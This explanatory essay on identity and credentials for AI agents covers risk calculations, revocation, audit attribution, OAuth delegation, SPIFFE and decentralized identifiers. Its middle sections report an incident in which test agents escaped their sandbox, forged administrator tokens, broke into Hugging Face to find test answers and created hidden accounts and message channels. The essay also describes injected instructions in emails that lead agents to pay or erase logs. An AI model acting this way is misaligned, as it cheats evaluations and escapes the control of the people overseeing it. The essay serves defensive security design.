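The chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the 20 agents in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the agents share one identity, any compromise exposes all 100 resources, so the expected exposure is about 33 resources a year. With separate identities, each limited to the five resources its agent needs, the expected exposure falls to 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2 resources a year.

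For *n* agents, each with *k* resources and a probability *p* of compromise, the expected exposure is *nk*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) with a shared identity and *nkp* with separate ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*

The number of resources cancels out. For the firm, the ratio is 16.6. It approaches 20, the number of agents, as compromises become rarer, and falls to 1 when every agent is certain to be compromised.

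| Yearly chance of compromise per agent | Expected exposure, shared identity | Expected exposure, separate narrow identities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| 2% | 33.2 | 2.0 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 87.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |

The chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the 20 agents is 33% whether they share an identity or have separate ones. Separate identities reduce what the attacker gets, usually from 100 resources to five. For the payment agent's own five resources, they cut the yearly chance of exposure from 33% to 2%.

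Counting resources also leaves out the fact that some, such as the permissions to order, approve and pay, are far more dangerous together. With a shared identity, an attacker has a 33% chance of getting all three in a year. If the identities are separate, the attacker has to compromise three particular agents, and the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. That figure is certainly too low for a real firm, because an attacker who controls the purchasing agent can try to persuade the other two instead of breaking into them.

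### Shared needs and shared flaws

The calculation assumes that the agents' needs don't overlap. Suppose instead that every agent needs its own five resources plus ten that all the agents use, such as the invoice register and the supplier list. Any compromised agent then exposes those ten, whether the agents share an identity or have separate ones. The expected exposure is about 37 of the 110 resources with a shared identity and about 5 with separate ones, so the ratio falls from 16.6 to about 7.

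The assumption that agents fail independently matters more. If all 20 run on the same model or harness, one flaw might let an attacker take over every agent at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this in a year and the attacker has no other way in. With a shared identity, the expected exposure is 0.02 × 100 = 2 resources. With separate identities, it is also 2, because the attacker gets all 20 identities, each with access to five resources.

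The two figures become equal because the figure for the shared identity falls, as twenty independent chances of losing everything become one. The figure for separate identities stays at 2 however closely the failures are linked, since each agent still has a 2% chance of exposing five resources. But when failures are linked, a firm with separate identities has a small chance of losing all 100 resources, instead of losing five in an occasional bad year.

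There is some evidence that copies of one model fail in the same way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent gained full control of the machine hosting its test environment on July 9, and a second agent running on the same model independently did the same later that night. Because these agents were attackers rather than victims, this is only indirect evidence that one hidden instruction would fool every agent built on a given model. Much of the other repetition in the incident was not independent, because the agents shared stolen credentials and working methods on an improvised message board.

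The invoice firm probably falls between the two extremes. Its agents may share a model, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice can mislead only the agents that read it. A flaw in the harness, or a single store holding every agent's key, as in the Drift theft, comes closer to making all the agents fail together. Running the purchasing and approval agents on different models would remove one shared weakness, though the firm would have to maintain and test both.

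### What narrower permissions contribute

If the firm issues 20 separate credentials but copies the old permissions into each, the expected exposure is still 33. The table compares three arrangements. In the middle column, each agent has a 1% chance of failing on its own, and a common flaw has another 1% chance of making them all fail.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | Half the risk from a common flaw | All agents fail together |
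|---|---|---|---|
| One shared identity with access to all 100 resources | 33 | 19 | 2 |
| 20 identities, each with access to all 100 | 33 | 19 | 2 |
| 20 identities, each with access to its own five | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By this measure, the whole reduction comes from narrower permissions, not from separate credentials themselves. But the firm cannot narrow the permissions while the agents share an identity, because that identity must have all 100 permissions. Olivier gives an example of an access rule that lets only one named service read and write payment records. The firm could not write such a rule if all 20 agents presented the same name.

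A firm gets most of the benefit of narrowing access even if it removes only the most obvious excess permissions. If each agent could reach its own five resources and those of one other agent, each resource would be reachable through two agents instead of one, and the expected exposure would be about 4.

A credential can also allow more than its assigned permissions suggest. OpenAI's test agents downloaded software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and many of them shared one Artifactory credential by design. On June 26, 2026, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens. One agent used the shared credential to obtain a genuine renewal token, submitted it with a forged administrator token, and received a valid administrator token. Separate credentials would probably not have prevented this, since an agent could have started the same attack with its own.

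### One credential for many clusters

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests they were taking. There they found a credential that the company had reused across systems. Hugging Face published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes it.

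Hugging Face ran its software on several Kubernetes clusters, each a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. An internal service called a connector handled access to these clusters. On July 11, the agents reached its credential in four steps:

1. They uploaded datasets built to exploit flaws in the software that processed them, which let them run commands inside Hugging Face's production systems.
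2. From there they started a program with special privileges and gained full control of the machine it ran on.
3. They read the secrets stored in the cluster. According to the security company AuthMind, a single stored object held 136 keys, and the connector's credential was among them.
4. They used that credential to pose as the connector.

The connector used one credential for all the clusters. noze reports that a provisioning error had put the connector's account in Kubernetes' most powerful administrator group. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* cites Hugging Face's statement that the agent had administrator rights on two clusters within one second. AuthMind reports that the connector had the same rights on nearly every cluster it served.

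OpenAI gives a narrower account. It says the agent used the credential to list about 54 possible destinations and obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, which it describes as read-only. Agents also created a privileged program in a second cluster. The two companies had different stakes, since one was the victim and the other operated the intruding agents. It remains uncertain how many clusters the agents could have changed.

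Credential reuse and excessive permissions both contributed to the damage the agents could have done. If each cluster had used its own connector credential, stored only in that cluster, the stolen one would have given access to only one cluster, even with full administrator rights. A shared credential with fewer rights would still have given access to many clusters, but the agents could have done less in each.

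noze concludes that "the chain broke on identities, not on code". That describes the later stages well, but the agents needed flaws in Hugging Face's code to get near the credential. The sharing made no difference to whether they got in, only to how far they could go afterwards, just as in the calculation for the invoice firm.

The agents also did much less than their access allowed. noze reports that Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions and found that the agents had read an internal database without changing it. Customers' models and datasets were unaffected. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. An intruder who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have used the same credential to do so.

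The connector was ordinary infrastructure, not an AI agent, so the case is evidence about reused credentials in general. It is still relevant to a firm whose agents share an account, because a service grants the same access to any program that presents a credential it accepts.

### The cost of revoking a shared credential

Revoking or replacing a stolen credential interrupts every program that uses it. If all 20 agents share the credential, revoking it stops them all and the firm can't pay its suppliers, whereas revoking one that only the reminder agent uses just delays some emails.

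False alarms make the difference larger. Suppose each of the 20 agents triggers one false alarm a year serious enough to revoke its credential, and installing a new one takes two hours. The firm loses 20 × 2 = 40 agent-hours a year if each agent has its own credential, but 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 if they share one, because each alarm then stops all 20 agents.

A stolen shared credential is also more dangerous to leave active, so in principle the firm should accept more disruption to revoke it. But revoking it will certainly cause an outage that everyone notices, while the theft is only suspected, so the person deciding may well choose to investigate for another day.

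*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), an article from the security vendor GitGuardian published in The Hacker News, describes this kind of delay. A security engineer can see that a leaked credential works but usually can't tell which services will fail without it, and the developers who know are busy with other work. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company attributes this to teams' fear of breaking something, but the figure alone doesn't prove that, since some owners may never have learned of the leak. The figure also doesn't separate shared credentials from those with a single user.

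A firm that waits until the next working day to revoke a credential may be too late to stop an attacker. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code in one Hugging Face program to administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

GitGuardian advises firms to issue a replacement credential, store it in a vault (a protected store for secrets), switch every program to it, watch for problems, and only then revoke the original. This order is sensible when a credential has leaked but nobody seems to be using it, but it is risky during an attack because the stolen credential keeps working throughout. If the attacker controls one of the 20 agents that share the credential and the firm doesn't know which, the switch will also give the attacker the new credential. With separate credentials, the firm can revoke the suspect agent's credential before replacing it and lose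 only that agent's work.

Revoking credentials also may not end the attacker's access. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials, and removed the shared credential from new test runs. On July 9, an agent reached the internet through other flaws in Artifactory. On July 19, agents in a separate test found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in readable storage, and used it to create a new administrator token.

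The firm therefore has to search everything the stolen credential could reach for new accounts, copied keys and altered settings. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. If the shared credential were stolen, the invoice firm would have to search 100 resources before it could safely restart its agents, whereas it could begin with five if the stolen credential were a narrow one.

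## What a shared identity does to accountability

After revoking a stolen credential and repairing the damage, the firm still needs to know which agent the attacker used. If its agents share an identity, the logs may not tell it:

1. When a service logs a request, it records the credential that came with the request.
2. A shared credential fits every agent that holds it.
3. Therefore, the log entry alone cannot show which of those agents sent the request.

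Only the word "alone" in the argument is open to doubt, because most firms keep other records that an investigator can compare with the log.

### One payment, twenty suspects

Suppose all 20 agents share an account called "svc-finance" and its password. At 14:32 on a Tuesday, the account is used to pay 23,400 euros on invoice 5388 to a supplier the firm has never ordered from. The payment service's log records the time, amount, invoice number and account, but any of the 20 agents could have made the payment.

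The scheduler, the program that starts and stops the agents, keeps its own record. It shows that at 14:32 only the purchasing, payment and reminder agents were running and the other 17 were idle. All three running agents could make payments through the shared account, so the payment agent is not the only suspect, even though paying invoices is its job.

The scheduler's record also can't rule out a thief outside the firm, who could have used a copied password at any time. Suppose the firm initially puts the probability of such a thief at 10% and divides the other 90% evenly among its agents, at 4.5% each. If about three agents are running at a typical moment, the probability of a thief stays at 10% after the check, and the probability for each of the three agents rises to 30%. The firm has ruled out 17 agents, but no remaining suspect is more likely than not to be guilty.

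To tell which of the three sent the request, the firm needs a record that connects it to one program, such as the sending machine's address. The firm would still have to find out whether the agent's model or an attacker's code triggered the payment, what input the model had received beforehand, and whether any employee had asked for the payment. If each agent had its own credential, the firm could narrow the suspects to one agent or someone who had stolen its credential, but it would still have to answer these other questions.

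### Finding, proving and clearing

The most immediate problem is that the firm doesn't know which agent to stop and repair. It can shut down all three suspected agents, but then it has to do without purchasing, payments and reminders for a day or two. If it picks one agent and guesses wrong, it repairs a healthy agent and leaves the compromised one running.

Proving to someone else which agent acted is harder. Suppose a contractor operates the purchasing agent, and the firm asks the contractor to cover the loss. The contractor can reply that 19 other agents had the same password. The firm's engineers may be fairly sure that the purchasing agent made the payment, but they cannot prove it from the log. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that need non-repudiation, and warns that shared credentials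 create "accountability gaps".

Questioning the agents would not settle the dispute. A model answers from what is in its context, which may no longer include the payment, and a compromised agent may give a false answer. Even an honest agent can be wrong about its own past. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself.

The firm may also need to clear an agent or person that someone has framed. In a scenario called "Incriminating Another User", OWASP describes an attacker who exploits weak authentication to perform sensitive actions under another user's identity. The other user becomes liable, and the attacker avoids detection. At the invoice firm, an attacker who controls the reminder agent could wait to make the false payment until the payment agent is processing a batch of invoices. The timing and type of action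 would both suggest that the payment agent made the payment, and its operator would have no log entry to show otherwise.

Separate identities make it harder to frame an agent, since the attacker would have to steal the payment agent's own credential. But a successful frame is more convincing, because investigators who see "payment-agent" in the log, rather than the shared "svc-finance", may think they have found the culprit and stop looking. The firm should therefore treat an agent's name in a log as strong evidence of which credential the sender used, and check whether that credential was stolen before blaming the agent or its operator.

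### Repudiation and untraceability in OWASP's list

OWASP covers lost attribution mainly under T8, Repudiation and Untraceability. It defines the threat as actions that nobody can trace back or account for, because of insufficient logging or a lack of transparency in how agents make decisions. It gives three scenarios:

- An attacker manipulates the records of a financial system so that unauthorized transactions are incomplete or missing.
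- An attacker triggers a security agent's actions in ways that leave little or no logging, so investigators cannot reconstruct what happened.
- An agent in a regulated industry produces incomplete audit trails because its logging keeps failing, and nobody can verify whether its decisions complied with the rules.

The log is incomplete in all three scenarios, but a shared identity causes the same problem even when the log is complete, because a record of every payment under "svc-finance" still shows only the account name. OWASP recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, enriched metadata and real-time monitoring. Enriched metadata would help the firm if it included a reliable name for the agent, but more log entries with the same account name would not.

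OWASP puts the framing scenario under T9, the entry on spoofing and impersonation, rather than T8. That makes sense as a classification of attacks, because the attacker uses a false identity. But a firm that reads only T8 might conclude that storing more logs will solve its attribution problem, when it also has to change how its agents authenticate.

Attribution can also fail when every agent has its own name in the log. In an OWASP scenario about rogue agents, one agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges, and each approves a part. The log may correctly record which agent approved each part without showing which one planned the fraud.

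### Rebuilding the event from other records

An investigator can use records other than the account name. A harness can give each task a random trace number and send it with every request the agent makes for that task. The network can record the address each request came from. The harness can also save the prompts the model received and the tool calls it made. Suppose the payment service stored a trace number with the payment at 14:32. The firm looks up the number, finds that it belongs to the reminder agent, opens the saved prompts, and reads an email with an instruction to pay invoice 5388.

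This is a serious objection to the argument for separate identities. Saved prompts are in one respect better evidence than a separate credential, because they can show why the agent acted. A similar approach also seems to have worked at OpenAI. Many of its test agents shared one Artifactory credential, yet the company could report that a single agent had used it to obtain an administrator token, so it must have relied on other records.

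How far the firm can trust such a reconstruction depends on who writes each record and whether an agent could alter it. The table assumes an attacker who controls one of the firm's agents.

| Record | Who writes it | Could the attacker falsify it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | The payment service | Not without breaking into the service | Which of the 20 agents used the account |
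| Trace number | The agent's harness, which sends it to the service | Yes, by sending another agent's number | Whether the number belongs to the sender |
| Network address | The network or the payment service | With difficulty | Which agent acted, if several run on one machine |
| Saved prompts and tool calls | The agent's harness | Yes, if the agent can write to the place where they are stored | Whether the record is complete |
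| Running times | The scheduler | Only with access to the scheduler | Which of the running agents acted |
| Bank statement | The bank | Not from inside the firm | Everything except that the firm paid |

The agent's own software therefore writes the records that best identify the agent. This matters little if an attacker has only misled the model, because ordinary code in the harness adds the trace number and the model usually cannot change it. But an attacker who runs code inside the reminder agent can attach the purchasing agent's trace number to the payment, and the payment service will accept and store it.

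A model with access to a broad set of tools can damage the records without any such break-in. OWASP describes two hypothetical examples. In one, an attacker manipulates an agent that manages a firm's servers into writing setup scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and disable logging. In the other, hidden instructions lead a logging agent in an expense reimbursement system to remove fraudulent transactions from the logs.

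A shared identity makes such tampering easier. If one of the 20 agents must delete old log files, "svc-finance" needs permission to delete them, and every agent that uses the account gets that permission too. The reminder agent could make the payment and then erase the evidence with the same password.

Investigators who lack trace numbers may try to match records by time. This works reasonably well for rare actions such as payments, but badly for common ones such as reading a supplier's file. If each of the 20 agents makes 2,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day, together they make about 1.4 calls per second. If the clocks on two systems may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, each log entry could match any call in a four-second window, during which the agents make between five and six calls on average.

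The objection therefore holds for ordinary errors, where nobody has tried to hide anything and the firm has kept good records. After an attack, reconstruction is only as reliable as the records the attacker could not reach. The firm can make it more reliable by copying all logs to a system where agents can add entries but not change them. It can also give each agent its own credential, so that the payment service checks the agent's identity itself and records the result instead of storing whatever the harness sent. These measures work best together, since the credential helps show which agent acted and the saved prompts help show why.

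The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a guide from an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to facts others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. The log could then show which version of the approval agent acted, which is useful if the firm has since changed the agent. The guide describes audit trails that "unambiguously tie actions to the agent identity". That wording is accurate, but an action tied to an agent's identity may not be the agent's own, because a thief can use the identity too.

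### An agent under a person's login

Agents also share identities with people. When an employee gives an agent a password, or runs it on a laptop where the employee is already logged in, every service treats the agent as the employee. The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by its threat-modelling group, calls the sharing of credentials between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. It reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' credentials to search email and documents during mergers, and that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. In each case, the log records the work as the person's.

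The response gives no names or numbers for these cases, so they show that the practice exists in sensitive work but not how common it is. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey, however, found it in almost a third of organizations.

When a person and an agent share a login, the consequences for the person can be worse than when 20 actors share one. If the agent wrongly rejects a claim under an adjuster's login, the adjuster has to prove that they did not do it. An adjuster who rejects a claim out of spite can also blame the agent, and the log can't be used to disprove that either.

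Shared identities also make it harder for security teams to detect hijacked accounts, which they do by watching for unusual behavior. The OpenID Foundation points out that their tools are built on the assumption that one credential belongs to one actor with consistent habits. An agent that opens 400 files at three in the morning under a partner's name will either set off constant alarms or lead the firm to ignore them, and an intruder could then open files the same way unnoticed.

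Giving the agent its own login solves only part of this, because an agent can also act through a person. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), a post from a company that sells login software, describes a hijacked agent that persuades a user to approve a malicious command. The user performs the final action, so it looks to an investigator like an ordinary decision by that user. Auth0 recommends asking for consent on a separate screen, with a risk summary that the agent did not write. This would also improve the evidence, since the firm could show what the user saw before agreeing.

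Human approvals become weak evidence when people have to give too many of them. NIST's blog post compares the problem to attacks that send a person one login request after another until they accept one. If the payment agent asks a clerk to confirm 200 payments a day, the clerk's name on the false payment proves little more than that the clerk pressed the button.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

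OAuth has a standard way to record both the person and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, specify how a program can trade one token for another, and they distinguish two kinds of result. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the person, and the service that receives it cannot tell the program from that person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it acts for the person. (Impersonation here is an arrangement that the authorization server permits, not an attack.)

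Suppose a finance clerk called Maria asks the payment agent to pay invoice 4471. With delegation, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Maria logs in, and the payment agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens, Maria's and its own.
3. The server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can contain a field that lists who may do so.
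4. The server issues a new token that names both of them.
5. The payment service checks the new token and writes both names in its log.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "firm-login-server",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1796375700,
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "pay-invoice-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time, 09:15 UTC on December 4, 2026. The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies Maria, the person the agent acts for. The "scope" field limits the token to one task. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the payment agent. Without "act", the token would be an impersonation token, and a payment made with it would look like Maria's own.

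The firm has to require delegation, because the standard makes the agent's own token optional. If the agent sends only Maria's token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends both, the server's settings determine whether the new token names both parties. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

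The standard can also record a chain of agents. If an orchestrator received Maria's request and passed it to the payment agent, the field could read `"act": {"sub": "payment-agent", "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}}`, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones nested inside. The payment service must decide on access using only the current actor and the token's main fields. An investigator can use the record of earlier actors afterwards, but the service cannot refuse the payment because of them.

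According to the OpenID Foundation, existing token formats do not cleanly represent a request that passes from a person through several agents, and the last service may see only the last agent. That seems slightly too strong, since nested actors exist for this purpose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) makes a more precise claim, that OAuth has the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token or to mark whether an actor is a person or an agent. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, and was due to expire on November 1, 2026.

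Delegation also identifies the agent only if each agent has its own identity. If all 20 agents authenticate as "svc-finance", the "act" field will read "svc-finance", and the firm will know only that Maria's request went to one of the 20. The token also shows only that Maria's authority covered the payment, not that she wanted it. If she asked for "all the approved invoices" to be paid and a false one was among them, her name will appear beside a payment she never considered.

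The token should also expire quickly. The OpenID Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent tasks, but its members have seen firms store four-month tokens for agents. Such a token could still name Maria as the source of an agent's authority long after she had moved to another department.

### Who answers for an agent

Attribution has a different purpose when the actor is software. An employee whose actions are logged under their name has a reason to behave, and the firm can dismiss them if they do not. The firm cannot fine an agent or make it pay for the loss. Identifying the agent is useful because the firm can then work out what to repair and which people have to explain what happened.

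Several people or firms might be accountable for the payment on invoice 5388. The contractor may have left a flaw in the purchasing agent. The firm's staff may have given the reminder agent access it didn't need. An employee may have asked for the payment, or an outsider may have planted the instruction in an email. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the firm can't tell which applies until it knows which agent acted and on whose authority. NIST's blog post therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

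When a small firm has built and runs all 20 agents itself, which agent acted is largely an internal detail, because the firm answers to its bank for every one of them. By sharing an account, such a firm mostly loses time in repairing the fault. Identifying the agent matters much more when contractors operate some of the agents, when employees could lose their jobs over what an agent did, or when an insurer or a court wants evidence that doesn't depend on the firm's word.

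In the United States, NIST's 2026 work on the subject consists of questions and advice. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way and how to tie those actions to a human authorization. This draft paper describes a planned project that would produce a practice guide. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project would not at first cover a dispute with an unknown firm's agent. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October Booth (2026) continued the series begun by the August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

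The EU's AI Act was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and neither article requires a separate identity for each agent. A firm could keep six months of entries that all read "svc-finance" without breaching the retention rule. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified each result.

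The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give more specific advice for the most capable agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include securing the systems that monitor agents and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them. Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. To classify the payment on invoice 5388 as a control incident, the firm would have to show that nobody had told the agent to pay, which requires a trustworthy record of what the agent read as well as the name of the account.

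## What cryptographic binding can and cannot prove

A log entry that names the approval agent is good evidence of who acted only if the service that wrote it checked the name against something an impostor could not copy. Cryptographic binding makes this check possible, and its mathematics is usually reliable. The harder problems are getting the right key to the right program and knowing what a successful check means.

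### From a running program to a verified approval

Suppose the firm gives the approval agent a workload identity under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, a proposal for an agent identity protocol, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues the identities. An approval then goes through these steps:

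1. An administrator gives the SPIRE server a rule. Under this rule, the name "approval-agent" belongs to any program that runs from a certain software image under a certain Kubernetes account.
2. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. Before trusting a helper, the server establishes which machine it is on, for example from a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the approval agent starts, its harness asks the local helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper finds out from the operating system and Kubernetes which program is calling, and compares the result with the rule.
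4. If the program fits the rule, the server signs a certificate that ties "approval-agent" to a new public key. The certificate typically lasts an hour, and the helper fetches a new one before it expires.
5. The model approves invoice 4471. The harness writes a message with the invoice number, amount and bank account, adds the recipient's name, the time and a one-time number, and signs all of it with the private key.
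6. The payment agent's harness verifies the certificate and the signature. It also confirms that the message names the payment agent as its recipient, that the time is recent and that the one-time number is new. If any check fails, it discards the message before the model reads it.

Without step 3, the program would need a first password to obtain its key, and a thief could copy that password from wherever the firm kept it. Each of the other elements stops a different attack.

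| Element | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's check of the program | Another program asks for the approval agent's identity | A program that fits the rule because the rule is too broad |
| One-hour certificate | A thief uses a copied key next week | A thief who uses it within the hour |
| Signature over the whole text | An impostor sends an approval, or someone changes the amount | A false approval that the real agent signs |
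| Named recipient | Someone forwards the approval to another service that would act on it | Misuse by the named recipient |
| Time | Someone delivers a genuine approval weeks late | A shorter delay |
| One-time number | Someone sends the same approval twice | A second copy sent to a payment agent that keeps a separate list |

The payment agent can detect a replayed message by its one-time number, but without timestamps it would have to store every number it had ever seen. If it rejects messages more than five minutes old and accepts timestamps up to a minute ahead of its own clock, it can delete each number after six minutes. At 600 approvals an hour, it would store about 60 numbers at a time. If the firm runs five copies of the payment agent, they must share the list, or an attacker could send the same approval to each copy and collect five payments.

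Some designs only partly prevent replay. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype whose signed token covers the request's number, the sender's role and its organization. The prototype rejects a token moved to a different request, because the number no longer matches, but accepts an exact copy of the whole request, because tokens never expire and it keeps no list of used numbers. Prakash's tokens expire, usually within an hour, but a thief can replay one until then unless the connection provides further protection.

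### Tying tokens and logs to a key

Besides DPoP, mutual TLS is the other common way to tie an access token to a key. Ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects most websites, has only the server present a certificate, while mutual TLS has the client present one too and prove that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the receiving service rejects the token if the client that sends it connected with a different certificate.

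Mutual TLS protects the whole request in transit, including the payment amount, which a DPoP proof does not cover. But this protection ends with the connection. At many firms, a gateway decrypts each request and forwards it to the service, so the payment agent has to rely on the gateway to report the sender correctly. An approval that waits in a queue has the same problem, because the connection that carried it no longer protects it.

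Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS leaves a lasting record of what the agent approved. A DPoP proof omits the body of the request. In mutual TLS, both ends hold the keys that protect the data, so the payment agent could have invented the message itself. A signature on the approval avoids both problems, and an auditor can verify it long afterwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026) similarly notes that SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange bind identity to a workload or token, not to each tool call. Its design authenticates every call against the person who most recently authorized the session.

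Signatures can also protect logs, and OWASP recommends signed, immutable ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an attacker alters entry 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. Deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still verifies, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. The agents should not hold the key that signs the log, because anyone who has it can rebuild the chain. In the fullest version of the prototype by Ali and colleagues, a control program outside the agent signs a record of every decision to allow or refuse a request.

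### Platform-issued and decentralized identities

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is also a platform-issued identity, but it identifies an agent, while a SPIFFE certificate identifies one running program, usually for a short time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a model, an agent with its instructions and tools, a running program, and a delegated authority. One agent may run as thousands of programs at once. Entra Agent ID gives the agent a lasting entry in the firm's directory, to which administrators can attach permissions. A firm may well use both, with Entra Agent ID for the agent and SPIFFE for each running copy.

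A central issuer suits 20 agents in one firm, because the firm can withdraw an agent's identity in one place. It is less convenient for the credit bureau's agent, which has no entry in the firm's directory. Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are meant for such cases, and their owners create them without applying to a central registry. A DID can be used to look up a document that lists the owner's public keys. The lookup often goes through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the owner, such as an auditor's statement that the agent belongs to the bureau.

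Anyone who steals an agent's key can produce the same signature as the agent, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) goes too far when it calls that signature an "incorruptible proof" of the agent's action. The paper also makes DIDs the main basis of trust in an agent's identity, but a fraudster can create a DID too. If the sender has the same DID as last week, the firm knows that the sender controls an authorized key for that identity, but not that the sender is the bureau. Prakash calls this problem circular because the firm needs an outside reason to trust the DID.

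A verifiable credential can supply that reason, but then the firm has to trust whoever issued the credential. Someone therefore still has to vouch for identifiers, even though decentralization removes the party that hands them out. Decentralization does let the firm and the bureau work without a common directory, and it lets the bureau replace its keys without asking every customer to update a setting.

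### Three designs and their measured delays

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines DIDs and verifiable credentials with a live test. If the credit bureau adopted this design, its staff would create two key pairs for the agent, one for changing its identity record and one for daily work, and register a DID on the Ethereum blockchain. Issuers would check claims about the agent's origin, model, tools and legal compliance, and sign credentials for the claims they accept.

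When the invoice firm's agent makes contact, it sends a fresh nonce. The bureau's agent returns the nonce with its credentials, signed with its working key. The firm's agent looks up the DID to get the public key and verifies the signature. It then checks that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, concerns the bureau's agent and has not expired.

A second stage tests the agent's current condition. The bureau's agent has to summarize a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit, which shows that its model and tools are working. The two agents can also compare hashes of their conversation to find out whether either has lost part of it.

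This second stage is useful for detecting faults but weak against a dishonest agent. The security proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that an attacker must forge a signature to report a false conversation hash. However, their threat model allows the attacker to control the agent, which has its own signing key. The agent can therefore compute the hash the other side expects and sign it, even if its model has read something else.

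Prakash's design, AIP, records delegation inside the credential. Suppose Maria, the finance clerk, asks the orchestrator to have some invoices paid. Her system creates a first block that sets the permissions, a spending limit and an expiry time. The orchestrator adds a second block that names the payment agent and narrows the permission to invoice 4471. Each party signs the block it adds, and a later block cannot widen what an earlier one granted. The payment service can verify the chain without contacting an authorization server. A temporary sub-agent needs no registration, because its public key serves as its identifier.

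The spending limit offers less protection than it appears to, because it applies to each token and does not keep a running balance. The firm's own software has to add up what the agent has spent. The final block, in which an agent records the result of its work, is only the agent's own account unless someone else checks and countersigns it.

The table compares the delays the researchers measured. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), another proposal for securing agents, provides a second measurement of the signatures themselves.

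| Design | What was timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | Registering one agent | 15.37 s |
| AgentDID | Authenticating one agent to another | about 6.5 s |
| AgentDID | Authentication and both live tests | about 13.5 s |
| AIP | Added to one tool call | 0.22 ms |
| AIP | Added to a delegation that took 2,749 ms, mostly model calls | 2.35 ms |
| Controlled Autonomy | Signing, then verifying | 0.023 ms, then 0.067 ms |
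| Authenticated Workflows | Signing, then verifying | 0.10 ms, then 0.09 ms |

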